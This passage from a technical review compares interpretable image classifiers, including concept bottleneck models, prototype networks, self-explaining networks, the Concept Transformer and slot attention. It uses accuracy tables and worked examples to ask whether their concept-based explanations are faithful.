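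The second sum adds up, over all candidates *s*, each one's similarity to the closest chosen phrase. It rewards variety, because once "brown fur" is in the set, "fur that is brown" adds almost nothing. A function with diminishing returns like this is called *submodular*. LaBo can therefore pick phrases one at a time, always taking the one that adds most, and still get a total within a constant factor of the best possible.

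A concept's score is the dot product of CLIP's image vector and the phrase's text vector, so there is no concept layer to train, only the label head. The head's weights start higher between a class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for that class, and a softmax keeps all weights positive. Every class therefore has a weight for every phrase, or 5,000 weights per class for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 per species for CUB.

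GPT-3's phrases help most when there are few training images. With one image per class, LaBo reached 62.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 39.3% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. But CLIP often matched phrases to images that people said they didn't describe. Yang and colleagues showed raters ten images of a class and asked which of them a highly weighted phrase described. They repeated this with the ten images that CLIP had matched most closely to the phrase. On CUB, raters said the phrase described 28% of the class images and 16% of CLIP's matches. Some phrases describe nothing visible, such as "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" for the arctic tern.

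### How accurate are these bottlenecks?

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the same backbone without a bottleneck. RN50 and ViT are types of network that CLIP can use as its image encoder.

| Bottleneck | Backbone | Concepts | Weights per class | Label accuracy | Without bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Post-hoc, example images | CLIP RN50 | 170 | Sparse | 52.0% | 70.1% |
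| Post-hoc, text | CLIP RN50 | 527 | Sparse | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Post-hoc, text and residual path | CLIP RN50 | 527 | Sparse, plus unnamed features | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Label-free | CLIP RN50 | 824 | 25–35 | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| LaBo | CLIP RN50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| **CUB** | | | | | |
| Post-hoc, example images | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 112 | Sparse | 58.8% | 61.2% |
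| Label-free | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 211 | 25–35 | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 81.9% | 84.5% |

The backbone matters more than the type of bottleneck. Changing only CLIP's image encoder raised LaBo's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 17 points. On CUB, the label-free and post-hoc bottlenecks each lost 2.4 points relative to their own backbones, so these figures don't show that either method is better. The label-free bottleneck's reported accuracy is more than 15 points higher, but so is its backbone's. Both groups took a bird-trained ResNet-18 from the same code library, but Oikarinen and colleagues measured 76.7% for it without a bottleneck, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 61.2%.

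On CIFAR-100, Oikarinen and colleagues list the post-hoc bottlenecks at 43.2% and 56.0%, where the table has 52.0% and 60.0%, perhaps because they used an earlier version of the post-hoc bottleneck paper. Yang and colleagues also use 56.0%, which gives LaBo a lead of 13.1 points rather than the 9.1 it would have against 60.0%.

A newer comparison, *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), avoids these problems by giving every model the same CLIP RN50 backbone and data splits. It reports 72.1% on CIFAR-100 and 70.1% on CUB for its own model, PS-CBM. Eight other bottlenecks, including two from 2025, reached between 62.3% and 68.8% on CIFAR-100 and between 58.6% and 68.0% on CUB.

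PS-CBM gives GPT-4o a few images of each class with the class name and prompts it for concepts. If two concepts have nearly the same pattern of CLIP ratings across the training images, PS-CBM merges them and assigns the merged concept to all the classes involved. For example, birds and airplanes can share "two wings", while only birds have "a beak".

PS-CBM beats a linear classifier on CLIP's features, which reached 69.8% and 67.4%. The gain probably comes from differences in training or in the features used, rather than from the concepts themselves. If the concept layer is linear, as in most of these models, the concept layer and the label head together compute a linear function of the features, which a single linear classifier on the same features could also represent.

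The way PS-CBM labels its training images may contribute. It marks a concept as present in a photograph only if CLIP's rating is high enough and the concept is on the list for the photograph's class. It marks a visible feature that isn't on the list as absent, so the concept layer partly learns to recognise classes. Accuracy also rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed each class one concept of its own. PS-CBM marks such a concept as present only in images of one class, so the concept can work as a detector for that class, whatever its name.

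Some other recent models find directions in the features first and name them afterwards. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to name the directions. DN-CBM names each direction with a single word. For one bird, its five most important concepts included "Worcestershire" and "Alexa". A replication led by Byrman, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), found that many of DN-CBM's features did not match their assigned names. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, DN-CBM reached 68.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 66.6% on CUB.

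### Why random words work almost as well

If a model can be accurate with concepts like "Worcestershire", its accuracy may not depend on what the concepts mean. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on CUB in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They made phrases of one to five random English words, used CLIP to score how well each phrase matched each bird photograph, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 phrases, the classifier was as accurate as one using bird descriptions written by GPT-3. It was slightly less accurate with 256 phrases, and its accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

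Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These did worse than random words when there were many phrases and better when there were few. They suggest that this is because CLIP's vectors for random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so a large set of them preserves almost everything in the image vector. The vectors for phrases about wings point in similar directions and so preserve less, but the phrases are at least relevant to birds.

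A small example shows how a label head can use meaningless scores. Suppose a backbone has two features, *a* and *b*, and the best evidence for a species is 3*a* − *b*. The bottleneck has two concepts with irrelevant names:

"Tuesday" = *a* + *b*

"gravel" = *a* − *b*

A head that gives "Tuesday" a weight of 1 and "gravel" a weight of 2 computes (*a* + *b*) + 2(*a* − *b*) = 3*a* − *b*, which is exactly the evidence required. The explanation would then list Tuesday and gravel as the reasons the bird belongs to the species. The head could not compute 3*a* − *b* from only one of the two concepts.

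Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Take a backbone with *d* features, *k* concepts in random directions, and any linear classifier on the features with weights **w**. On average over the random directions, the best linear head on the concept scores can imitate that classifier with a squared error of at most

*λ* × (1 − *k*/*d*) × ‖**w**‖²

where *λ* is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. CLIP RN50 has 1,024 features, so 824 random directions, as many as the label-free bottleneck has concepts for CIFAR-100, would already reduce the bound by 80%.

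### Limiting the number of concepts per class

In the example, the head needed both concepts to recover the evidence. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models that use the same small number of concepts. They measure this with the *number of effective concepts*, or NEC, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. A head limited to five concepts per class can do little to reconstruct the backbone's features from random scores, and five concepts are few enough for a person to check.

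VLG-CBM is a new model designed to work under this limit. A language model lists concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, looks for them in the training images. VLG-CBM drops any concept the detector never finds. The remaining detections become present-or-absent labels for the concept layer, which also trains on crops around the detected regions. A sparse final layer then learns to predict the class from the concepts.

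The next table gives label accuracy with five effective concepts per class. The random rows use a concept layer that Srivastava and colleagues filled with random numbers and never trained. LaBo has no result in the last column because it requires CLIP.

| Concepts | CIFAR-100, CLIP RN50 | CUB, CLIP RN50 | CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free | 56.5% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
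| LaBo | 44.8% | 42.0% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP features, the limit works as intended. Random concepts fall well behind, and VLG-CBM loses little accuracy. But with the bird-trained backbone, random concepts reach 68.9% accuracy and beat the label-free bottleneck by 15 points. This backbone has already learned to separate the 200 species, so even a random mixture of its features probably contains a lot of information about the species. So limiting the number of concepts doesn't rule out meaningless ones when the backbone was trained on the same classes.

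The limit also disadvantages some designs more than others. A sparse head can use a different five concepts for each species. Yan and colleagues' model has a dense head, so Srivastava and colleagues had to restrict it to the same five concepts for all 200 species, and its accuracy on CUB fell to 3.6%. Yan and colleagues had reported 60.3% with 32 concepts and a different CLIP encoder.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the common practice of showing users only the five most important concepts. On CUB, they deleted all but the five largest weights per species from each trained model. This changed 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, so a list of five concepts often leaves out what decided the label. Only 0.12% of predictions changed for VLG-CBM, which had been trained with a five-weight limit.

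VLG-CBM's detector labels an image only with concepts listed for that image's class, so the concept layer can learn the class along with the concept, as in PS-CBM. The detector also doesn't remove every unsuitable phrase. The explanations that Zhao and colleagues show for VLG-CBM include "distinctive song", which no photograph can contain, and "similar to other vireo species", which nearly names the class.

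Zhao and colleagues object that controlling the number of effective concepts means changing how a model trains. They propose a measure that anyone can compute for a finished model, called *concept-efficient accuracy*, or CEA:

CEA = accuracy / (log*ₖ m*)^*β*

Here *m* is the number of concepts and *k* is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that could distinguish all the classes. For CIFAR-100, *k* is 7, because seven answers have 128 combinations, and for CUB it is 8. Zhao and colleagues set *β* to 0.25. In their comparison, LaBo had an accuracy of 68.1% on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 concepts. The logarithm of 5,000 to base 7 is 4.38 and its fourth root is 1.45, which gives a CEA of 47.1%. PS-CBM had a CEA of 53.6% on CIFAR-100 and 53.3% on CUB, compared with 50.8% and 51.0% for VLG-CBM.

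The penalty for extra concepts is mild. If LaBo reached the same accuracy with 500 concepts instead of 5,000, its CEA would rise only to 50.9%. The formula also has no term for what the concepts mean, so a random bottleneck with the same accuracy and size would get the same score.

### Do post-hoc concepts mean what their names say?

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examined the concept scores directly. They use "post-hoc" for any bottleneck on a fixed backbone, including label-free bottlenecks and VLG-CBM. They call the concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as such a layer can on the images it will classify.

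Schmalwasser and colleagues first repeated the random-concept test with more kinds of bottleneck. On both CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy approached that of the backbone without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts grew. Bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the backbone's features from the random concepts' scores, and its error fell as the number of concepts rose. They argue that the features can be recovered from far fewer concepts than there are features, because real images occupy only a small part of the feature space.

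Checking the concepts themselves requires images whose concepts are known. Elements, an artificial dataset, provides images of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. Each bottleneck had to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. It was tested once with its own trained label head and once with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should work too.

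| Where the concept labels came from | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, trained head | Label accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, as in VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

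The trained heads were almost perfect in every case, even where the correct rule barely beat random guessing, which would score about 3%. These heads had learned to use the concept scores in ways that the concepts' names don't describe.

In the second row, the labels were right but the images were of a different kind. The same mismatch can occur when a post-hoc bottleneck learns "stripes" from Broden's photographs and then scores the tiny images of CIFAR-100. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the new images. They train a classifier on the backbone's features to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it separates them, the less the concept directions should be trusted. On Elements, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy between image sets, and above 0.85 in a smaller test with CUB and Broden.

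The other rows show that the kind of labelling error matters as well as the number of errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that a linear concept layer can still learn the right concept from wrong labels if, for every feature,

average of (assigned label − true label) × feature = 0

Random mistakes roughly satisfy this condition, because they cancel out over many images. But if a model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, its errors correlate with the features for water, and the concept layer learns to score water as "boat". On Elements, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated with the backbone's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same for the 50 bird concepts they checked on CUB, but not for errors they added at random.

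The 4% for Grounding DINO probably overstates the problem for real photographs, because the detector learned from natural images and often failed to find simple shapes on a white background. Its 85% concept accuracy may also come largely from marking concepts absent. By average correlation, Grounding DINO had the least systematic errors of the three models (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), although its concepts worked worst with the correct rule. Correlation alone is therefore an unreliable way to choose a labelling model, since it does not measure the size of the errors.

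## How do prototype networks and concept transformers explain a label?

In most of the bottlenecks described so far, each concept has a name before training starts. SENN, BotCL, and ProtoPNet and its successors instead learn their concepts from the class labels alone, so a person has to look at what each concept picks out and name it. In *MCPNet*, Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024) attribute this approach to the difficulty of getting concept labels. The Concept Transformer, by contrast, uses named concepts and needs human annotations to connect the names to images.

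### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. A *prototype* is a learned feature vector that stands for one such part. Each of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 starts with 10 prototypes of its own, which makes 2,000. For a new photograph, the network works as follows:

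1. The backbone outputs a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image.
2. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance *d*² to each of the 49 vectors.
3. It turns every distance into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)), where the tiny constant *ε* keeps the result finite when the distance is zero.
4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, a step called max-pooling.
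5. A linear label head turns these similarities into a total for each species.

A squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.9, and 0.3 gives about 1.5. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to a Brewer's sparrow head prototype. The explanation for a red-bellied woodpecker pairs the bird's head with a prototype head (similarity 6.499) and its wing with a prototype wing (4.392).

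Training has three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes while the head stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other. One penalty pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, so the explanation can show a real patch for each prototype. The third stage retrains the head and shrinks the negative weights towards zero, so that a species gets its points mostly from its own prototypes.

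Because projection moves the prototypes, it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the totals of the top two species differ by at least

2 × *m* × log((1 + *δ*)(2 − *δ*))

where *m* is the number of prototypes per species and *δ*, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. With 10 prototypes per species, the required gap is about 14 or more whatever the value of *δ*. The guarantee therefore covers only predictions with a wide lead.

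On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet reached between 76.1% and 80.2% label accuracy, depending on the backbone. Compared with the same backbone without prototypes, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 points lower to 2.9 points higher. Later papers usually quote 84.8%, which Chen and colleagues got by adding the totals of three networks with different backbones on cropped photographs. On full photographs, three networks reached 80.8% together and between 72.7% and 75.7% separately.

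*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the head is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third is less certain because training doesn't specify which parts the network should use. Some prototypes represent background, and Chen and colleagues prune those whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. A picture of a wing also doesn't show whether its colour, stripes or outline produced the match, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a further explanation to each prototype.

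The highlighted patch may also misrepresent where the evidence came from. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the photograph's size and draws a box around the top 5% of pixels. But in a deep backbone, each of the 49 vectors used to compute that map can depend on the entire image, as *ProtoMask* (2025) points out, so a change outside the box can alter the similarity. ProtoMask uses segmentation masks to cut out parts of the image and processes them as separate views.

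### Deformable, pooled and transformer versions

*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) divides each prototype into four or nine parts that can shift position from image to image, which helps when birds are in different poses. It measures similarity by the angle between vectors instead of the distance between them.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes for common features such as yellow feathers. The model learns to assign each species up to 10 prototypes from a pool of 202. A prototype's score is its highest similarity to any part of the image minus its average similarity across the image, so a prototype that matches the whole background scores low. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPool reached 80.3% on CUB, compared with 79.5% for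 a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes. It reached 85.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. The pretraining probably explains most of that increase, because a larger ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet reached only 81.5%.

PIP-Net treats each channel of the feature grid as a map of where one prototype occurs, so it has no separate prototype vectors. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) therefore call its prototypes indirect in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that have no clear meaning, and offers a way to split prototypes that mix several concepts.

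*ProtoPFormer* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adapts prototypes to vision transformers. These networks split an image into patches and pass information between all of them, so each patch's vector also contains information from elsewhere in the image. When Xue and colleagues added ordinary prototypes to a vision transformer, many of the prototypes matched the background. ProtoPFormer adds global prototypes for the vector that summarises the whole image. For its local prototypes, it keeps only the 81 patches that most influence that vector and penalises matches that are scattered across the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) calculates each species' total score from separate terms for parts and pairs of parts, and each term depends only on the patches to which the explanation attributes it.

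### Self-explaining networks and BotCL

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear label head and let its weights change with the image. Their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, computes

total for a class = *θ*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + *θ*₂(*x*)*h*₂(*x*) + …

where *h* is a concept score for image *x* and *θ* is the relevance of that concept to the class in this image. The concepts come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. To interpret a concept, a person looks at the training images that score highest on it. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

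If the relevances could change freely, they alone could determine the label, and the concept scores would explain little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise the difference between how the total responds to a small change in the pixels and how it would respond if the relevances were constant. Similar images should then get similar relevances. To measure faithfulness, they removed concepts and checked whether removing those with the highest relevance lowered the probability of the predicted class the most.

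Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) returned to a strict bottleneck in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. Their model, BotCL, learns 50 concept vectors for CUB. For each concept, an attention step gives every position in the feature grid a value between 0 and 1, which is high where the concept occurs. The concept score is the hyperbolic tangent of the sum of these values, so it is near 0 if the concept is absent and near 1 if it is clearly present. A linear head predicts the species from the 50 scores alone.

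BotCL has no concept labels, so Wang and colleagues tried two other training signals. For the *reconstruction loss*, a second network rebuilds the image from the concept scores. This works for handwritten digits, whose strokes are usually in the same place, but 50 scores can't describe an arbitrary photograph. The *contrastive loss* compares pairs of images. It rescales the scores to between −1 and 1, multiplies the two images' scores concept by concept, adds the products and converts the sum to a probability that the images belong to the same class. If two images match on four of five concepts, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3 and the probability is 95%. The penalty is then 0.05 if they do belong to the same class and 3.05 if they don't.

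Wang and colleagues compared both versions with SENN, ProtoPNet and an ordinary ResNet-18, the backbone they used for BotCL.

| Model | Label accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| BotCL, contrastive loss | 74.0% |
| ResNet-18 without concepts | 73.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5% |
| BotCL, reconstruction loss | 69.3% |
| SENN | 64.2% |

The contrastive loss uses the species labels, so it directly trains the model to give photographs of the same species similar concept scores. Fifty scores are enough to encode the 200 species even if the concepts don't match visible features. The scores also contain more information than whether a concept is present. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues pushed the scores harder towards 0 and 1, which they attribute to lost information such as the size of the area a concept covers.

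Two other tests examined the concepts themselves. On artificial images whose classes were combinations of five shapes, BotCL reached 99.8% accuracy, but a single concept usually covered several shapes. For the birds, Wang and colleagues showed 30 people the regions that each concept highlighted and asked them to choose phrases to describe them. People chose a phrase rather than "none of them" in 87% of answers, compared with 95% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two people chose exactly the same phrases only 53% of the time, and only 60% of the time for the hand-marked regions, so people may disagree about how to name a concept after the model has learned it.

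### The Concept Transformer

Rigotti and colleagues start with named concepts and replace the label head with an attention layer. Such a layer compares a *query* with a list of *keys* and mixes the *values* that belong to the keys, giving more weight to better matches. In the Concept Transformer, the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the concepts:

1. A vision transformer outputs a vector for each patch of the photograph, and a linear map turns the vector of patch *p* into a query **q**ₚ.
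2. Each concept *c* has a learned vector. Two more linear maps turn it into a key **k**_c and a value **v**_c.
3. The attention *α* from patch *p* to concept *c* grows with **q**ₚ · **k**_c / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors. A softmax makes each patch's attention add up to 1 over all concepts.
4. The average of *α* over all patches is the concept's *relevance*, *γ*_c.
5. A final linear map turns each value into one weight *β* per species.

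The result is a sum over the concepts:

total for species *i* = *γ*₁*β*₁ᵢ + *γ*₂*β*₂ᵢ + …

The weights, unlike SENN's relevances, are the same for every photograph, so the photograph affects the label only through *γ*. For birds, Rigotti and colleagues use two of these layers and average their totals. One layer handles the concepts that describe a part, and the other compares a summary vector of the whole image with the global concepts.

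The two blackbirds from the earlier example show how the sum works. Suppose a photograph of a red-winged blackbird has only four patches, with these invented attention values:

| Patch | Red wing | Black underparts | Yellow eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Belly | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Head | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Average (relevance)** | **0.300** | **0.475** | **0.225** |

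With the same weights as before (4, 2 and −1 for the red-winged blackbird, −3, 2 and 3 for Brewer's blackbird), the totals are 1.925 and 0.725, so the model gives the red-winged blackbird a probability of 77%. The relevances don't measure the probability that a concept is present, because they are shares of attention and even the background patch divides its attention among the three concepts.

Nothing in this calculation connects the vector called "red wing" with red wings. That connection comes from the *explanation loss*. From the annotations, Rigotti and colleagues build a table *H* of the attention each patch should give each concept. The loss adds up the squared differences between *H* and the actual attention:

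total loss = label loss + *λ* × Σ (*α* − *H*)²

If *λ* is zero, the model learns only from the species labels and the concept names mean nothing.

### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Rigotti and colleagues describe these explanations as "faithful by design" and support this with Proposition 1, which proves two results about a concept and its preferred class. The preferred class is the one for which the concept has its highest weight, assuming there is no tie. Setting the concept's relevance to zero, with the others unchanged, always lowers the probability of that class, and the relevance and the probability are positively correlated.

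The proof uses only the softmax that turns totals into probabilities. The probability of class *s* is

*P*(*s*) = 1 / Σᵢ exp(totalᵢ − total*ₛ*)

If *β*_cₛ is larger than *β*_cᵢ for every other class *i*, concept *c* adds a negative term, *γ*_c(*β*_cᵢ − *β*_cₛ), to each of those classes' differences in the exponent. Removing the concept raises these differences, so the sum grows and the probability of *s* falls. In the example, setting the relevance of "red wing" to zero changes the totals to 0.725 and 1.625, and the probability of the red-winged blackbird falls from 77% to 29%.

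The guarantee is narrow even for the step from attention to label, because each concept has only one preferred class. The 108 concepts can therefore cover at most 108 of the 200 bird species. For at least 92 species, the proposition doesn't guarantee that removing any concept would lower the species' probability. The sum is more informative here because it gives each concept's exact contribution to every total.

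The claim about correlation also requires the other relevances to stay fixed. They can't all stay fixed, because the relevances are shares of attention that add up to 1, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. If the concepts that lose relevance have higher weights for the species, the probability of that species can fall while the first concept's relevance rises.

Another difficulty is that Rigotti and colleagues state the proposition for a single set of attention values, but their experiments use several sets in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own weights, but their published code averages the attention over the heads and returns the average as the explanation. Suppose "red wing" has a weight of 3 for a species in one head and −1 in another. If its relevance is 0.4 in the first head and 0 in the second, it adds 1.2 to the species' total. If the relevances are swapped,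 it subtracts 0.4. The explanation shows an average relevance of 0.2 in both cases.

The proof's most important limit is that it never uses the concepts' names. It would still hold if "red wing" and "yellow eye" swapped names, or if the model had trained without any annotations. It shows that attention affects the label, but not that attention to "red wing" depends on a red wing in the photograph. The patch vectors come from a vision transformer, which Xue and colleagues found mixes information from the whole image into every patch. Hong and colleagues rely on the same proposition when they call their model faithful.

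### The original results on birds

On CUB, the Concept Transformer reached 88.0% label accuracy when trained with concept annotations and part locations, and 76.9% without them. The difference is 11.1 points, but Rigotti and colleagues, who reported both accuracies, put the gain at 8–9% in their introduction and at 8.2% in their results. The larger gain is probably right, because Hong and colleagues reran the model and measured 86.4% with annotations and 75.4% without.

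The annotations helped less on the other two datasets. On the odd-or-even digit task, they raised accuracy by about 5% when there were only 100 to 500 training images. With 7,000 images, the model reached 99% with or without them. On aPY, a set of everyday objects with attributes such as "wheel" and "furry", accuracy was 61.2% without the explanation loss and between 60.1% and 61.5% with it, even though the loss made the concept predictions much more accurate. The attributes in aPY describe whole objects and have no locations, so the locations in the bird annotations may partly explain the large gain on birds.

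Rigotti and colleagues compare the Concept Transformer's 88.0% accuracy with 84.8% for three combined ProtoPNet networks on cropped photographs. The backbones also differ, and the comparison includes no plain vision transformer, so it can't show whether explaining the label through concepts lowers accuracy, or whether the lead over ProtoPNet comes from the Concept Transformer or its backbone.

Two further tests examined attention. In the first, Rigotti and colleagues started with an empty image and inserted patches one at a time, beginning with those that gave the most attention to any one concept. The share of images for which the model had reached its final prediction rose to half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when the order was random. This is evidence that the model relies on high-attention patches, but the test does not distinguish between concepts. In the second, they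 recoloured a photograph of a cardinal from red to blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", and the predicted species changed to indigo bunting. This connects attention with a named feature, but only in one photograph, and the whole bird had changed colour, not just its forehead.

Hong and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100 allows a broader check because each image's known class serves as its concept. Their Concept Transformer predicted the right superclass for 92.1% of the images but gave the most attention to the right class for only 73.3%. At least 18.8% of the images therefore got the right label with a wrong concept as the main explanation. For example, the model correctly labeled a photograph of a boy as "people" but gave the most attention to "baby".

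## What changes when concepts are formed from separate objects?

Most of the models described so far compute each concept score from the whole photograph. If the photograph shows two pelicans, a single score for "pelican" can't show that there are two, or where each one is. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) criticizes concept bottleneck models for turning an image into one overall list of concepts even when the task depends on separate objects.

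The complaint applies less well to the Concept Transformer, where each patch of the photograph has its own attention weight for every concept. Hong and colleagues instead criticise that model for using the same vector for a concept, such as "mainly brown", in every photograph. A winter wren can appear anywhere in the picture, so the patches that show its colour vary between photographs. They argue that a fixed vector may fail to capture which patches matter.

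Hong and colleagues recompute the concept vectors for every photograph using slot attention. The model in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* instead uses a detector to cut out the objects, then scores the concepts on each cutout.

### Slot attention, step by step

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, wanted a network to divide a scene into objects without seeing any outlines. Their method uses *slots*, which are vectors that each gather information from part of the image. It works as follows:

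1. Draw a random starting value for every slot from one normal distribution, whose mean and spread the network has learned.
2. Use linear maps to turn each patch *i* into a key **k**ᵢ and a value **v**ᵢ, and each slot *j* into a query **q**ⱼ. The match between them is *M*ᵢⱼ = **k**ᵢ · **q**ⱼ / √*D*, where *D* is the length of the vectors.
3. Apply a softmax across the slots, so that the slots' shares of each patch add up to 1: *A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*M*ᵢₗ).
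4. Divide each slot's shares by their total over all patches: *W*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢⱼ / Σₗ *A*ₗⱼ.
5. Use these weights to average the patch values for each slot.
6. Combine the average with the slot's previous value in a small recurrent network, called a gated recurrent unit.

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

Step 3 makes the slots compete, because one slot's share of a patch can grow only if the other slots' shares shrink. When Locatello and colleagues applied the softmax across the patches instead, as ordinary attention does, several slots could take the same patch, and performance dropped sharply.

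A small example uses two slots and a photograph of a black tern divided into three patches. Each patch has two features, the first high for bird and the second high for water. To keep the arithmetic short, the keys, queries and values are the vectors themselves, and the average in step 5 replaces the old slot. Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6), so they are nearly alike.

In the first round, the wing patch (3, 0) has a match of 1.8 / √2 = 1.27 with slot A and 1.2 / √2 = 0.85 with slot B. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.60 and 0.40. Slot A's shares of the three patches are 0.60, 0.54 and 0.40, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The weighted averages move slot A to about (1.9, 1.1) and slot B to about (1.4, 1.6). The slots are now further apart, so the next round separates the patches more clearly.

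| Patch | Features | Slot A's share, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | (3, 0) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Belly, with some water | (2, 1) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Water | (0, 3) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Slot B has the rest of each patch. After three rounds, slot A is at (2.4, 0.6) and mostly represents the bird, while slot B is at (0.8, 2.2) and mostly represents the water. Which slot represents the bird depends on the random starting values.

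The simplified version in the example is close to soft k-means, an older method for grouping data. Locatello and colleagues tested a similar simplification on computer-generated scenes of up to six simple shapes. They scored how well the groups matched the true objects, with random grouping at about 0 and perfect grouping at 100. The simplified version scored 75.5 and the full version 98.8, so the learned maps and the recurrent update improve the grouping.

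The network learns to form groups only because they help with another task, such as rebuilding the image from the slots or listing the objects' properties. Locatello and colleagues warn that slot attention "does not know about objects per-se" and could equally group by colour or region. In one of five training runs on images of puzzle-like blocks, it cut the images into stripes. The researchers also expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, which are common in bird photographs. They suggest that the attention maps may help make predictions more transparent, but say that more work is needed on how useful the maps are for this.

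Researchers are still revising the method. The number of slots is normally fixed in advance. *MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove this limit, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) studies how to merge slots.

### The three versions that Hong and colleagues compared

Hong and colleagues tried the original method and two later versions, which differ in how the slots start and how the network learns.

Training normally traces the error back through every round of slot attention. *Object Representations as Fixed Points* (Chang, Griffiths and Levine, 2022) found that this makes training unstable, because the module becomes increasingly sensitive to small changes in its slots. Since the slots almost stop changing after enough rounds, the paper's *implicit slot attention* adds one more round at the end and traces the error through that round alone. The change takes one extra line of code, and in one test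 it cut the error in rebuilt images almost sevenfold.

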